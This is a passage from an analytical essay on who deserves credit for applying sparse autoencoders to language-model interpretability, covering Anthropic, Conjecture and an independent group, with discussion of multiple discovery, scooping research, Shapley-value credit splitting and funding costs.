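Cunningham and colleagues wrote that they were "building on" the interim report and described their approach as similar to that of Yun and colleagues. They dated the report to 2023, although it appeared in December 2022. Sharkey, who supervised the project and co-authored the paper, was partly citing his own earlier work.

Anthropic's most direct statement on credit is in the related-work section of *Towards Monosemanticity*, where Bricken and colleagues wrote that Sharkey and colleagues "deserve credit for focusing on dictionary learning and especially the sparse autoencoder approach". They added that Anthropic had been exploring it as only one of several approaches. This fairly generous acknowledgement credits Sharkey's team at Conjecture with choosing the right method early, without saying that Anthropic took the method from them.

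The same section describes the independent work as a "parallel investigation by our colleagues Cunningham et al.", which *Toy Models of Superposition* had motivated. "Colleagues" here means fellow researchers, since none of the five authors listed an affiliation with Anthropic. The section also presents the interim reports as a series by Cunningham and colleagues, but Sharkey co-wrote the first report with Braun and Millidge, and only Sharkey also co-wrote the Cunningham paper.

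Bricken and colleagues discussed the forum posts individually, including the replications and the July results on Pythia-70M. They also used some of Riggs's features as evidence, because similar features for German text and capitalised titles appeared in Anthropic's model. The two models differed in design, so the match suggested that the features were not accidents of one training run.

In its summary of the interim report, Anthropic mistakenly wrote that Sharkey and colleagues had applied dictionary learning to a one-layer transformer. The report describes a six-layer one, and the smaller model in the April slides also had six layers. Anthropic's own model had one layer, so the error makes the earlier experiment look more like Anthropic's than it was.

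The summary is also too favorable in crediting Sharkey and colleagues with identifying a large overcomplete set of features. In December 2022, they could not tell whether their autoencoders had found any real features in the language model.

Bricken and colleagues thanked Cunningham and three of Cunningham's four co-authors, Riggs (under the name Logan Smith), Huben and Ewart, for detailed comments. They also thanked Olshausen, whose work on images had started this line of research. The omission of the fourth co-author, Sharkey, is weak evidence of a slight, because the acknowledgements were for feedback and the paper credits his research elsewhere. The interim report acknowledges Bricken's comments.

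Three days after Anthropic's paper appeared, Huben, of the independent group, wrote in *Comparing Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning to Ours* that both teams had followed the lead of Sharkey, Braun and Millidge, but that he did not know how directly their post had inspired Anthropic. He thought both teams had been pleasantly surprised to learn of each other's work, and he saw the overlap as a form of replication.

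In his later retrospective, Sharkey called the two papers "parallel works" that used the method identified in his interim report, or a slight modification of it. This ties Anthropic's paper more closely to the report than Anthropic's own account does. Bricken and colleagues called their autoencoder "similar" to Sharkey's and said they chose it based on their own trials of several methods. The accounts are consistent about who published first but don't establish how much one team took from the other.

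### The complaint about missing academic work

A reader of the Cunningham paper complained on a forum that it did not seem to have a related-work section and that most of the citations in its introduction were to other AI safety groups, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Redwood Research. The reader listed several academic papers on sparse and interpretable networks that the independent researchers might have missed.

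One author replied that he had searched the literature, though perhaps not enough. He had focused on sparse coding and on ways to decompose a model's activations, and had found little beyond the work of Yun and colleagues. He had seen almost none of the papers on the reader's list, which he said suggested "a big hole" in his knowledge, and he promised to add more background.

The complaint about the habit of citing within a small community was fair, but most of the suggested papers were not direct forerunners. They described ways to make a network sparse during training, for example by penalising its activations or changing its attention mechanism, whereas Cunningham and colleagues decomposed models that were already trained. Their introduction did cite Olshausen and Field's 1997 paper for the general problem.

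The papers on word vectors were the closer forerunners, though neither the reader nor the author mentioned them in this exchange. Faruqui, Arora, Subramanian and their colleagues had all learned sparse dictionaries from pretrained word vectors. A fixed word vector is arguably not an activation, so the author's answer about activations may be roughly correct. But the mathematics is the same, and Subramanian and colleagues had also used an autoencoder.

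The interim report has a similar gap. It cites Olshausen and Field and other general work on sparse coding, but neither the word-vector papers nor Yun and colleagues. Of the three groups, Anthropic gave academic researchers the fullest credit. Its 2023 paper names five projects on word vectors and the work on BERT.

### Whom later work names

In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues again started their history of dictionary learning with Olshausen and Field. They described the 2021 paper by Yun and colleagues and earlier work on embeddings as a foundation for the excitement at the time. They wrote that many of these papers had anticipated later ideas about superposition, though in different language.

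In its history of dictionary learning, "Scaling Monosemanticity" credits two papers, one by Bricken and colleagues and one by Cunningham and colleagues, with showing that sparse autoencoders could extract interpretable features from transformers. It also cites a paper by Tamkin and colleagues on a variant of the method. The running text of this history does not name the interim report by Sharkey and colleagues.

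That omission can reasonably be defended, because Templeton and colleagues were listing work that had found interpretable features in transformers, which the interim report had not done. But their history moves from *Toy Models of Superposition* to the papers of autumn 2023, so a reader would not learn who first tested the method in public. Anthropic had said eight months earlier that Sharkey and colleagues deserved credit for this contribution.

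Familiarity may also have played a part. Bricken, Cunningham and Tamkin, each the first author on one of the three named papers, were by 2024 co-authors of *Scaling Monosemanticity*, while Sharkey, Braun and Millidge were not. Cunningham's group therefore had someone on the team to represent its work. This does not show favoritism, since the three papers were natural ones to cite anyway.

In September 2024, the interpretability company Goodfire published *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, a post describing tools for examining and changing the behaviour of Meta's Llama 3. The post cited the interim report, the Cunningham paper and *Towards Monosemanticity* together for the method, but did not mention the earlier work by Olshausen and Field, the word-vector papers or Yun and colleagues.

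Templeton and colleagues credited the academic work but left out the interim report, and Goodfire did the reverse. Two examples are too few to show how the field as a whole assigns credit, but they do show that not everyone forgot the forum posts or the academic papers. Researchers writing on the forums were also still linking to the interim report in the spring of 2024, including Google DeepMind's interpretability team in its first progress update.

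Shortened references can also leave out individual people. Goodfire's list names Sharkey alone as the author of the interim report, and only Cunningham and Sharkey for the paper that followed, although Cunningham, Ewart and Riggs had marked themselves as equal contributors to that paper. The usual short form, "Cunningham et al.", also omits Ewart and Riggs. The conference version lists Huben first, so the same paper can appear in reference lists under two different names.

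A brief history of sparse autoencoders on language models could avoid most of these problems with five citations: Yun and colleagues for dictionary learning on a transformer, Elhage and colleagues for the motive, Sharkey and colleagues for the first public test, and the two papers of autumn 2023 for the evidence. An account that goes back further would also need to cite Olshausen and Field and the word-vector research.

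### Multiple discovery

A commenter on Huben's comparison called the two papers a case of multiple discovery, in which several people reach the same result at about the same time. The sociologist Robert Merton, who made this idea well known, assembled 264 cases in 1961 and argued that multiple discovery is the normal pattern in science. On this view, it is unsurprising that two groups published similar papers within a few weeks of each other.

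This is only loosely a case of independent discovery, though, because the groups were not isolated. Both had started from *Toy Models of Superposition*. Bricken had commented on the interim report before its publication, and members of the Cunningham group later commented on Anthropic's paper. The resemblance between the interim report and the 2018 work of Subramanian and colleagues may be a better example. The Conjecture researchers did not cite that work, but they may still have known of it.

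Merton also described the Matthew effect, in which a famous scientist tends to receive more recognition than an unknown one for a comparable contribution. Anthropic was much better known than Conjecture or a group of researchers working partly without an institution, so the effect would favor Anthropic even where others had published first.

For example, one reader's review of the interim report apparently described it as a reproduction of Anthropic's results. Someone replied that neither the report nor the Cunningham paper could reasonably count as a reproduction of *Towards Monosemanticity*, given their dates and contents. The reader apologised for confusing the order, was "more impressed" with the report as a result, and rewrote the review.

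The new version called the report "an early paper that Anthropic then built on", although Anthropic itself described the report as parallel work. After first giving Conjecture too little credit, the reader may have overcorrected.

### What it costs to be second

Economists have measured how scientists divide credit when two teams make the same discovery. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The biologists upload each structure to a shared database, usually soon after submitting a paper. The database hides it until about the time of publication, typically two to six months later.

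If two teams upload the same structure before either version becomes public, both must have finished without seeing the other's result. Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017. They compared the team whose structure came out first with the team it scooped. The winners were not chosen at random, but the outcomes were hard to predict from the teams' experience or prestige, which makes the comparison more reliable.

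Scooped papers received 21 percent fewer citations than the first paper, or about 44 percent of the pair's total. Most of the difference came from where the papers appeared. When Hill and Stein adjusted for the journal, the gap shrank to 4 percent. Scientists expected a much larger gap. In a survey of 822 structural biologists, the average guess was 59 percent fewer citations.

The division of citations depended on reputation. A high-reputation laboratory that scooped a little-known one received 65 percent of the pair's citations, while a little-known laboratory that scooped a high-reputation one received 46 percent. The high-reputation laboratory therefore got slightly more than half of the citations even when it published second, as the Matthew effect predicts.

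Judged by publication date, others scooped Anthropic, first with the interim report and then with the Cunningham paper. Based on Hill and Stein's figures, we would expect credit to be split almost evenly between Anthropic and its less famous rivals, with Anthropic slightly ahead. Templeton and colleagues' pairing of the two 2023 papers is consistent with that. They named Bricken first even though the Cunningham paper had appeared earlier, but alphabetical order would have given the same result.

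This comparison has limits. A protein has essentially one correct structure, so a second paper on it mostly confirms the first, but the two papers on sparse autoencoders studied different models and offered different evidence. If readers give Anthropic more attention, they may be responding to its blind ratings and its control with shuffled weights as well as to its name. Journal editors, who account for much of the penalty in structural biology, had no part in *Towards Monosemanticity*, which Anthropic published on its own website. Of the two, only the Cunningham paper went through peer review at a conference.

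The 2024 work on scaling more closely resembles the races in the database, because OpenAI published its results only about two weeks after Anthropic. Anthropic published first and so has priority, but such a short gap is a poor reason to treat OpenAI's result as a copy.

The interim report is harder to compare with a scooped or winning paper, because the Conjecture researchers published it before they had a finished result. By contrast, 80 percent of the structural biologists in Hill and Stein's survey said they rarely or never circulated findings before journal publication. Secrecy protects a team's claim to the complete discovery. The Conjecture researchers deliberately gave up that protection, and other teams then produced the results that later authors usually cite.

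## How much difference the independent work made

The order of publication does not show whether or when Anthropic would have reached the same method without the independent researchers. That depends on what Anthropic's team knew and when, and on what they were already doing.

### Contact between the groups

Trenton Bricken is the main link between the work at Conjecture and the work at Anthropic. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge thanked him for comments on their interim report, which is dated 13 December 2022 on GreaterWrong (2022), a mirror of the forum LessWrong. He later repeated their experiments on artificial data at Anthropic, where his colleagues credited him with first implementing sparse autoencoders and arguing for them. This suggests but does not prove that he brought the idea from Conjecture to Anthropic.

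Bricken's career suggests a more complicated history. According to *Trenton Bricken CV*, he was a visiting researcher at Berkeley from September 2022 to January 2023, working with Bruno Olshausen, one of the founders of sparse coding. He joined Anthropic in January 2023 to work on "disentangling superposition using sparse coding". He therefore read Conjecture's report while working with Olshausen, before joining Anthropic, and would already have known about sparse dictionaries. He had also influenced the report, whose appendix tests an idea from his research on noise.

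He could still have learned from the report that the simplest version works. Sharkey and colleagues were slightly surprised that an autoencoder recovered the true features instead of just reconstructing the data well. They said this had not been obvious to "a couple of other researchers" they had talked to who were working on the same problem. In December 2022, the result was useful to anyone choosing between a simple autoencoder and a more elaborate solver.

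### What Anthropic was already doing

The strongest evidence against a large effect is a comment that Tristan Hume, who led an early version of Anthropic's dictionary learning project, left under the report. He wrote that his team had been "working on very similar things at Anthropic recently" and was also training autoencoders by gradient descent.

Hume gave enough detail to make this convincing. His team had used artificial data and small networks trained on handwritten digits. The artificial data was simpler than Conjecture's, with uncorrelated, equally common features. They had their own way of choosing the starting weights and their own measure of recovery, based on the distance between true and learned vectors. A bend in their loss curve showed the right dictionary size on artificial data, but they found no such bend on real data, much the same problem Conjecture had met. They had not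 tried using Conjecture's three signs of a good dictionary.

The comment's exact date is uncertain, but it cannot be earlier than the report. If Hume wrote it in December 2022, Anthropic was training autoencoders before Bricken arrived, and Bricken's "initial" implementation must have begun while he was at Berkeley or followed an earlier attempt. If Hume wrote it several weeks into 2023, Bricken could have read the report and brought the approach with him. The amount of work Hume described makes an earlier start more likely.

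Contact continued in 2023. In May, Anthropic's team thanked Sharkey and colleagues for helpful comments on its work and reported results in mean max cosine similarity, a measure it credited to them. This is the clearest case of Anthropic adopting something from Conjecture, but the team already had its own measure for a similar purpose.

### The choice of an autoencoder

The same notes from May 2023 are the best evidence of how Anthropic chose its method. The team called dictionary learning its "top contender" for separating features, but had not settled on an autoencoder. For its published experiments on artificial data, it used a classical method that alternates between finding sparse strengths for a fixed dictionary, using an L1 penalty, and finding the dictionary that best fits those strengths.

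The interim report had proposed what the team called "some heuristics" for deciding how many features a dictionary should have. To answer the same question, the team proposed choosing the dictionary that takes the least information to record together with its feature strengths. A larger dictionary takes more information to record, but it can make the strengths sparser and therefore shorter to record. This method found the true number of features on artificial data in 32 dimensions. It did not work on a language model, so this part of Conjecture's influence did not give the team a usable method.

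Anthropic's researchers also worried that classical methods might solve a subtly different problem than the one they cared about. They wrote that their concerns favored "the kind of sparse autoencoder setup explored by Sharkey et al." But they had found autoencoders more fragile and more sensitive to settings, and hoped for a method as easy to train as the classical ones. Five months after the interim report, the team had tried the autoencoder but was still undecided.

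Anthropic had decided on autoencoders by October. Before then, Cunningham and Riggs had published autoencoder results on real language models, which Anthropic's researchers read and discussed. Over roughly the same period, Bricken and Adly Templeton worked through the settings, introduced restarts for dead features and found how much data the method needed. Their work directly addressed the complaint that autoencoders were fragile. The reasons Bricken and colleagues gave for choosing autoencoders do not depend on anyone else's results.

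Anthropic's researchers did credit an outside source for one part of the design, the offset that centres the data. They tested it after reading Marius Hobbhahn, who had written two posts extending Anthropic's work on superposition and had noticed that some small models shift their data to avoid the effect of ReLU. Because they credited him, the lack of any similar credit to the replications of June and July is weak evidence that those replications had no similar influence.

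The independent work probably led Anthropic to choose the autoencoder somewhat sooner, or with more confidence. It is less likely to have changed the choice itself, since the classical solvers had done badly in the team's own trials.

### Months gained

Sharkey estimated that the interim report "probably" sped up the research agenda by between 0.1 months (about three days) and 4 months, and he did not try to narrow that range. He had a stake in the answer, but he also knew about private conversations that outsiders did not.

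*Towards Monosemanticity* appeared 295 days after the interim report, a little under ten months. If the report saved Anthropic four months, its team would otherwise have published in February 2024, nearly fourteen months after the report. That is hard to reconcile with Hume's comment or with the notes from May, when the team was already building the infrastructure for a large-scale test. A saving of three days is easy to believe, because a few useful conversations could save that much time. For Anthropic's own progress, a gain of days or weeks fits the evidence better than one of several months.

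People outside Anthropic gained more, because they could not see what its team was doing until it published:

| Public result | First independent version | First version from Anthropic | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary learning on artificial features, as a test of undoing superposition | 13 December 2022 | May 2023 | about 5 months |
| A sample of labelled features from a language model | 30 April 2023 | 4 October 2023 | about 5 months |
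| Comparison of such features with neurons | 17 July 2023 | 4 October 2023 | 11 weeks |

Outsiders could have gained at most these leads, and only by using the results. For months, few outsiders used them. The first public replication by outsiders appeared on 2 June 2023, 171 days after the interim report. From the end of April until Anthropic's paper, at least nine forum posts on sparse coding linked to the report, including the follow-up by its own authors.

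The top of Sharkey's range is therefore plausible for independent researchers but not for Anthropic. Since Anthropic did the scaling, the smaller figure is more relevant to when the method reached a production model.

### Whether any one team was critical

A reader of *Comparing Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning to Ours* concluded from the two papers of autumn 2023 that "no one team is critical". The reader argued that many teams race for easy results in a period of multiple discovery, so slowing the research down would require stopping all of them.

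How much one team matters depends on how many others there are. Suppose that each of N equally good teams works independently, that each would need 12 months on average, and that each is as likely to succeed in one month as in any other. The first success then takes 12/N months on average. Removing one team delays it by

12/(N − 1) − 12/N = 12/(N(N − 1)) months

The delay is six months with two teams, two months with three, 0.6 months with five, and 0.13 months, or about four days, with ten. In this model, Sharkey's range corresponds to between two and three teams at one end and about eleven at the other. The reader's claim holds near the upper end of that range but not near the lower end.

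In a 2024 hiring notice in its Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's team estimated that there were perhaps 50 full-time positions in mechanistic interpretability worldwide. The team had 17 people, about a third of the total, and had hired ten of them during 2023, so it started that year with about seven or fewer unless several people had left. A field this small could not have supported ten strong teams working on one problem.

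The teams were not independent either, since both papers depended on *Toy Models of Superposition*. Without it, the work at Conjecture might not have started when it did, and the Cunningham group would then have had no interim report to build on. The appearance of two papers in the same season therefore does not prove that the discovery was inevitable. *Toy Models of Superposition* came from Anthropic, which makes the company harder to replace than the order of publication suggests.

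By 2024 more teams were working on sparse autoencoders, including OpenAI's, so a large company could probably have dropped out without delaying the first scaled autoencoder by much.

### Confirmation, code and people

A second team that gets the same result makes an error less likely, so the independent work could have mattered even if it saved no time. Bricken and colleagues cited the Cunningham paper's results on larger models and said their own preliminary results pointed the same way, so the cited results were more informative to their readers than to them.

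Other researchers could have provided some of this confirmation. Neel Nanda's replication accompanied Anthropic's paper, and he would presumably have done it anyway. But he worked mainly on a one-layer model, as Anthropic had. Without the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, readers in October 2023 would have had little reason beyond Anthropic's word to think the method worked on deeper models.

Open code mattered mostly to people without access to a company's tools. Conjecture kept its code private, and the long gap before the first outside replication suggests that this slowed others down, although the weak language model results may also have discouraged them. Cunningham and Riggs released a public version on 2 June, and Riggs reported features in Pythia-70M only about five weeks later. Anthropic had its own software, and there is no sign that its team used the public version.

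By June 2023 Sharkey, Braun and Millidge had all left Conjecture. Sharkey co-founded Apollo Research and had moved to Goodfire by the time Filan (2025) interviewed him in *41 - Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*.

Cunningham's move to Anthropic brought his experience directly into the work on scaling. But Anthropic was hiring quickly and would have given the job to someone else if he had not joined, so his contribution is the difference between what he did and what that person would have done. That difference may have been real, because in 2023 very few people outside the company had trained sparse autoencoders on several language models. He got that experience from the summer's project, which would have had this benefit even if nobody had read the paper.

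Bricken similarly connects Anthropic to academic research. He came from Olshausen's group, and may have drawn as much on its work as on Conjecture's.

### Dividing a joint result

Two common methods turn such judgements into numbers. A group's but-for contribution is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Its Shapley value is the average of what it adds when it joins, taken over every order in which the groups could have joined.

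Suppose the result is worth 100 with both groups, 90 with Anthropic alone, 20 with the independent researchers alone, and 0 with neither. These numbers are invented to show how the methods work. Without Anthropic, the value falls from 100 to 20, so Anthropic's but-for contribution is 80. Without the independent researchers, it falls to 90, so theirs is 10. The two contributions add up to 90, leaving 10 credited to neither group because either could have supplied it.

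For the Shapley value, let Anthropic join first. It adds 90, and the independent researchers then add 10. If they join first, they add 20 and Anthropic adds 80. The averages are

Anthropic: (90 + 80)/2 = 85

Independent researchers: (20 + 10)/2 = 15

The unclaimed 10 has been split equally. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Assumption | But-for: Anthropic, independents | Shapley: Anthropic, independents |
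|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 80, 10 | 85, 15 |
| Anthropic alone would have reached 98 | 80, 2 | 89, 11 |
| The independents alone would have reached 60 | 40, 10 | 65, 35 |
| The independents alone would have reached 0 | 100, 10 | 95, 5 |
| Someone else would have reached 80 anyway | 20, 10 | 15, 5 |

The row with 60 makes sense if the result to be divided is a demonstration on small language models, which the independent researchers produced. The starting figure of 20 is more reasonable if the result is the scaled method, which needed a large company's chips and engineers. The row with 0 applies if removing Anthropic also removes *Toy Models of Superposition*. In that row, the but-for contributions add up to 110, more than the whole result, because the groups depend on each other.

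The last row treats a third group, such as OpenAI, as part of the background. The world then gets 80 even without Anthropic or the independents, which leaves 20 to divide between them. The independents add nothing without Anthropic. Anthropic's share shrinks most because it is the group OpenAI could have replaced.

The third group could also claim a share. Suppose it could do everything that Anthropic could. Either company then reaches 90 alone, the two together also reach 90, and either one reaches 100 with the independent researchers. Each company's but-for contribution is zero, since the other would have done the work, while the independents' remains 10. Splitting credit by but-for contribution alone would therefore give the companies nothing, even though the result required at least one of them. The Shapley values are 43.3 for each company and 13.3 for the independents.

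The opposite happens if another small group could have done exactly what the independent researchers did. The independent researchers' but-for contribution then falls to zero, and their Shapley value falls to 8.3.

Sharkey's estimate of the delay, 0.1 to four months, can replace one of the invented numbers. If the method is useful for five years, with equal value in each month, a delay of 0.1 months loses 0.17 percent of the value and a delay of four months loses 6.7 percent. The independent researchers' but-for contribution is then between 0.17 and 6.7. If they could still have reached 20 alone, their Shapley value is between 10.1 and 13.3. The starting case assumed a loss of 10, which amounts to a delay of six months, so it credits them with a larger but-for contribution than Sharkey's estimate does.

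The Shapley value hardly changes because it depends mostly on what the independent researchers would have achieved alone, which is the number we have the least evidence for. It is a reasonable way to divide a prize among people who have already done the work. A funder deciding whether to pay for the work needs the but-for figure for the grant rather than for the group, since the researchers may do the work without the money.

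### What the work cost

Conjecture's investors in effect paid for the interim report, because its authors did the work as part of their jobs there. Gifts from CoreWeave and OpenAI supported the Cunningham paper, but it is unclear who paid for the researchers' time, which was probably the largest cost.

The computing was cheap. Even a thousand of the group's autoencoder runs, each under an hour long, would have cost less than $2,000 at an assumed $2 an hour for a graphics card.

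Based on the dates, an upper estimate of the labour is 35 person-months, or $280,000 at an assumed $8,000 a month. Three people at Conjecture could have spent about three months on the project between *Toy Models of Superposition* and the interim report, which makes nine person-months. Sharkey and colleagues did the follow-up mainly in January and February 2023, adding at most six person-months. Five people worked on the Cunningham paper between June and September, adding at most 20. The true total is probably lower, since the Conjecture team wrote in April that it had had little time for the project.

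For comparison, seven people signed Anthropic's note on dictionary learning in May 2023. If they worked on it full time from January to September, they spent 63 person-months, not counting the work of the October paper's other 17 authors.

If the $280,000 project gained four months, each month gained cost $70,000, which would be a bargain for almost any funder. If it gained only 0.1 months, the cost was $2.8 million per month gained. That is more than the whole field cost per month at the time, assuming its 50 or so positions cost $20,000 a month each, or $1 million together. On those assumptions, the project paid for itself if it moved the entire field forward by about nine days. The gain would have to be larger if only part of the field benefited, and larger still if the method is worth less than people expected in 2023, as later comparisons with simpler tools suggest.

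### What a funder can infer

The low cost estimate covers only one project, which people remember because it worked. Conjecture ran many other short projects. If the sparse autoencoder report was the only one that mattered, that success could have cost as much as the $10 million or so that the company had raised, about 36 times the estimate above. That figure is too high, because the company also spent money on other things. Anyone who uses the report to defend the policy of publishing quickly, as Sharkey did, also has to count the projects that the policy produced and nobody followed up.

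To see how much this kind of selection matters, suppose a funder is unsure whether small independent projects succeed 1 percent or 10 percent of the time. If the funder picks one project at random and it succeeds, that is strong evidence for the higher rate, because the success is ten times as likely under it.

Now suppose someone searches 50 projects and reports a success if there is one. The chance of finding at least one is 39 percent under the lower rate and 99 percent under the higher, so a reported success is only about 2.5 times as likely under the higher rate. With 500 projects, the search almost always finds a success under either rate, so the funder learns practically nothing from it about which rate is true.

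The case shows that a few people with little computing power can reach the same method as a leading company at about the same time, given open models, public text, a published theory to test and an experienced supervisor. This gives funders reason to believe that such work can be done outside large companies. To learn how often it happens, a funder would have to list every project in some group, such as one summer of a mentoring programme, before looking at the results, and then check which projects other researchers used.

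The way people recognise success is also biased. The independent work on sparse autoencoders became well known largely because Anthropic pursued the same method and scaled it up. A project that resembles a large company's existing work is more likely to look important afterwards, but the company would probably have reached the same result without it. If an independent group finds something that no company is working on, the finding could make much more difference, but it could also be much more likely to be ignored.
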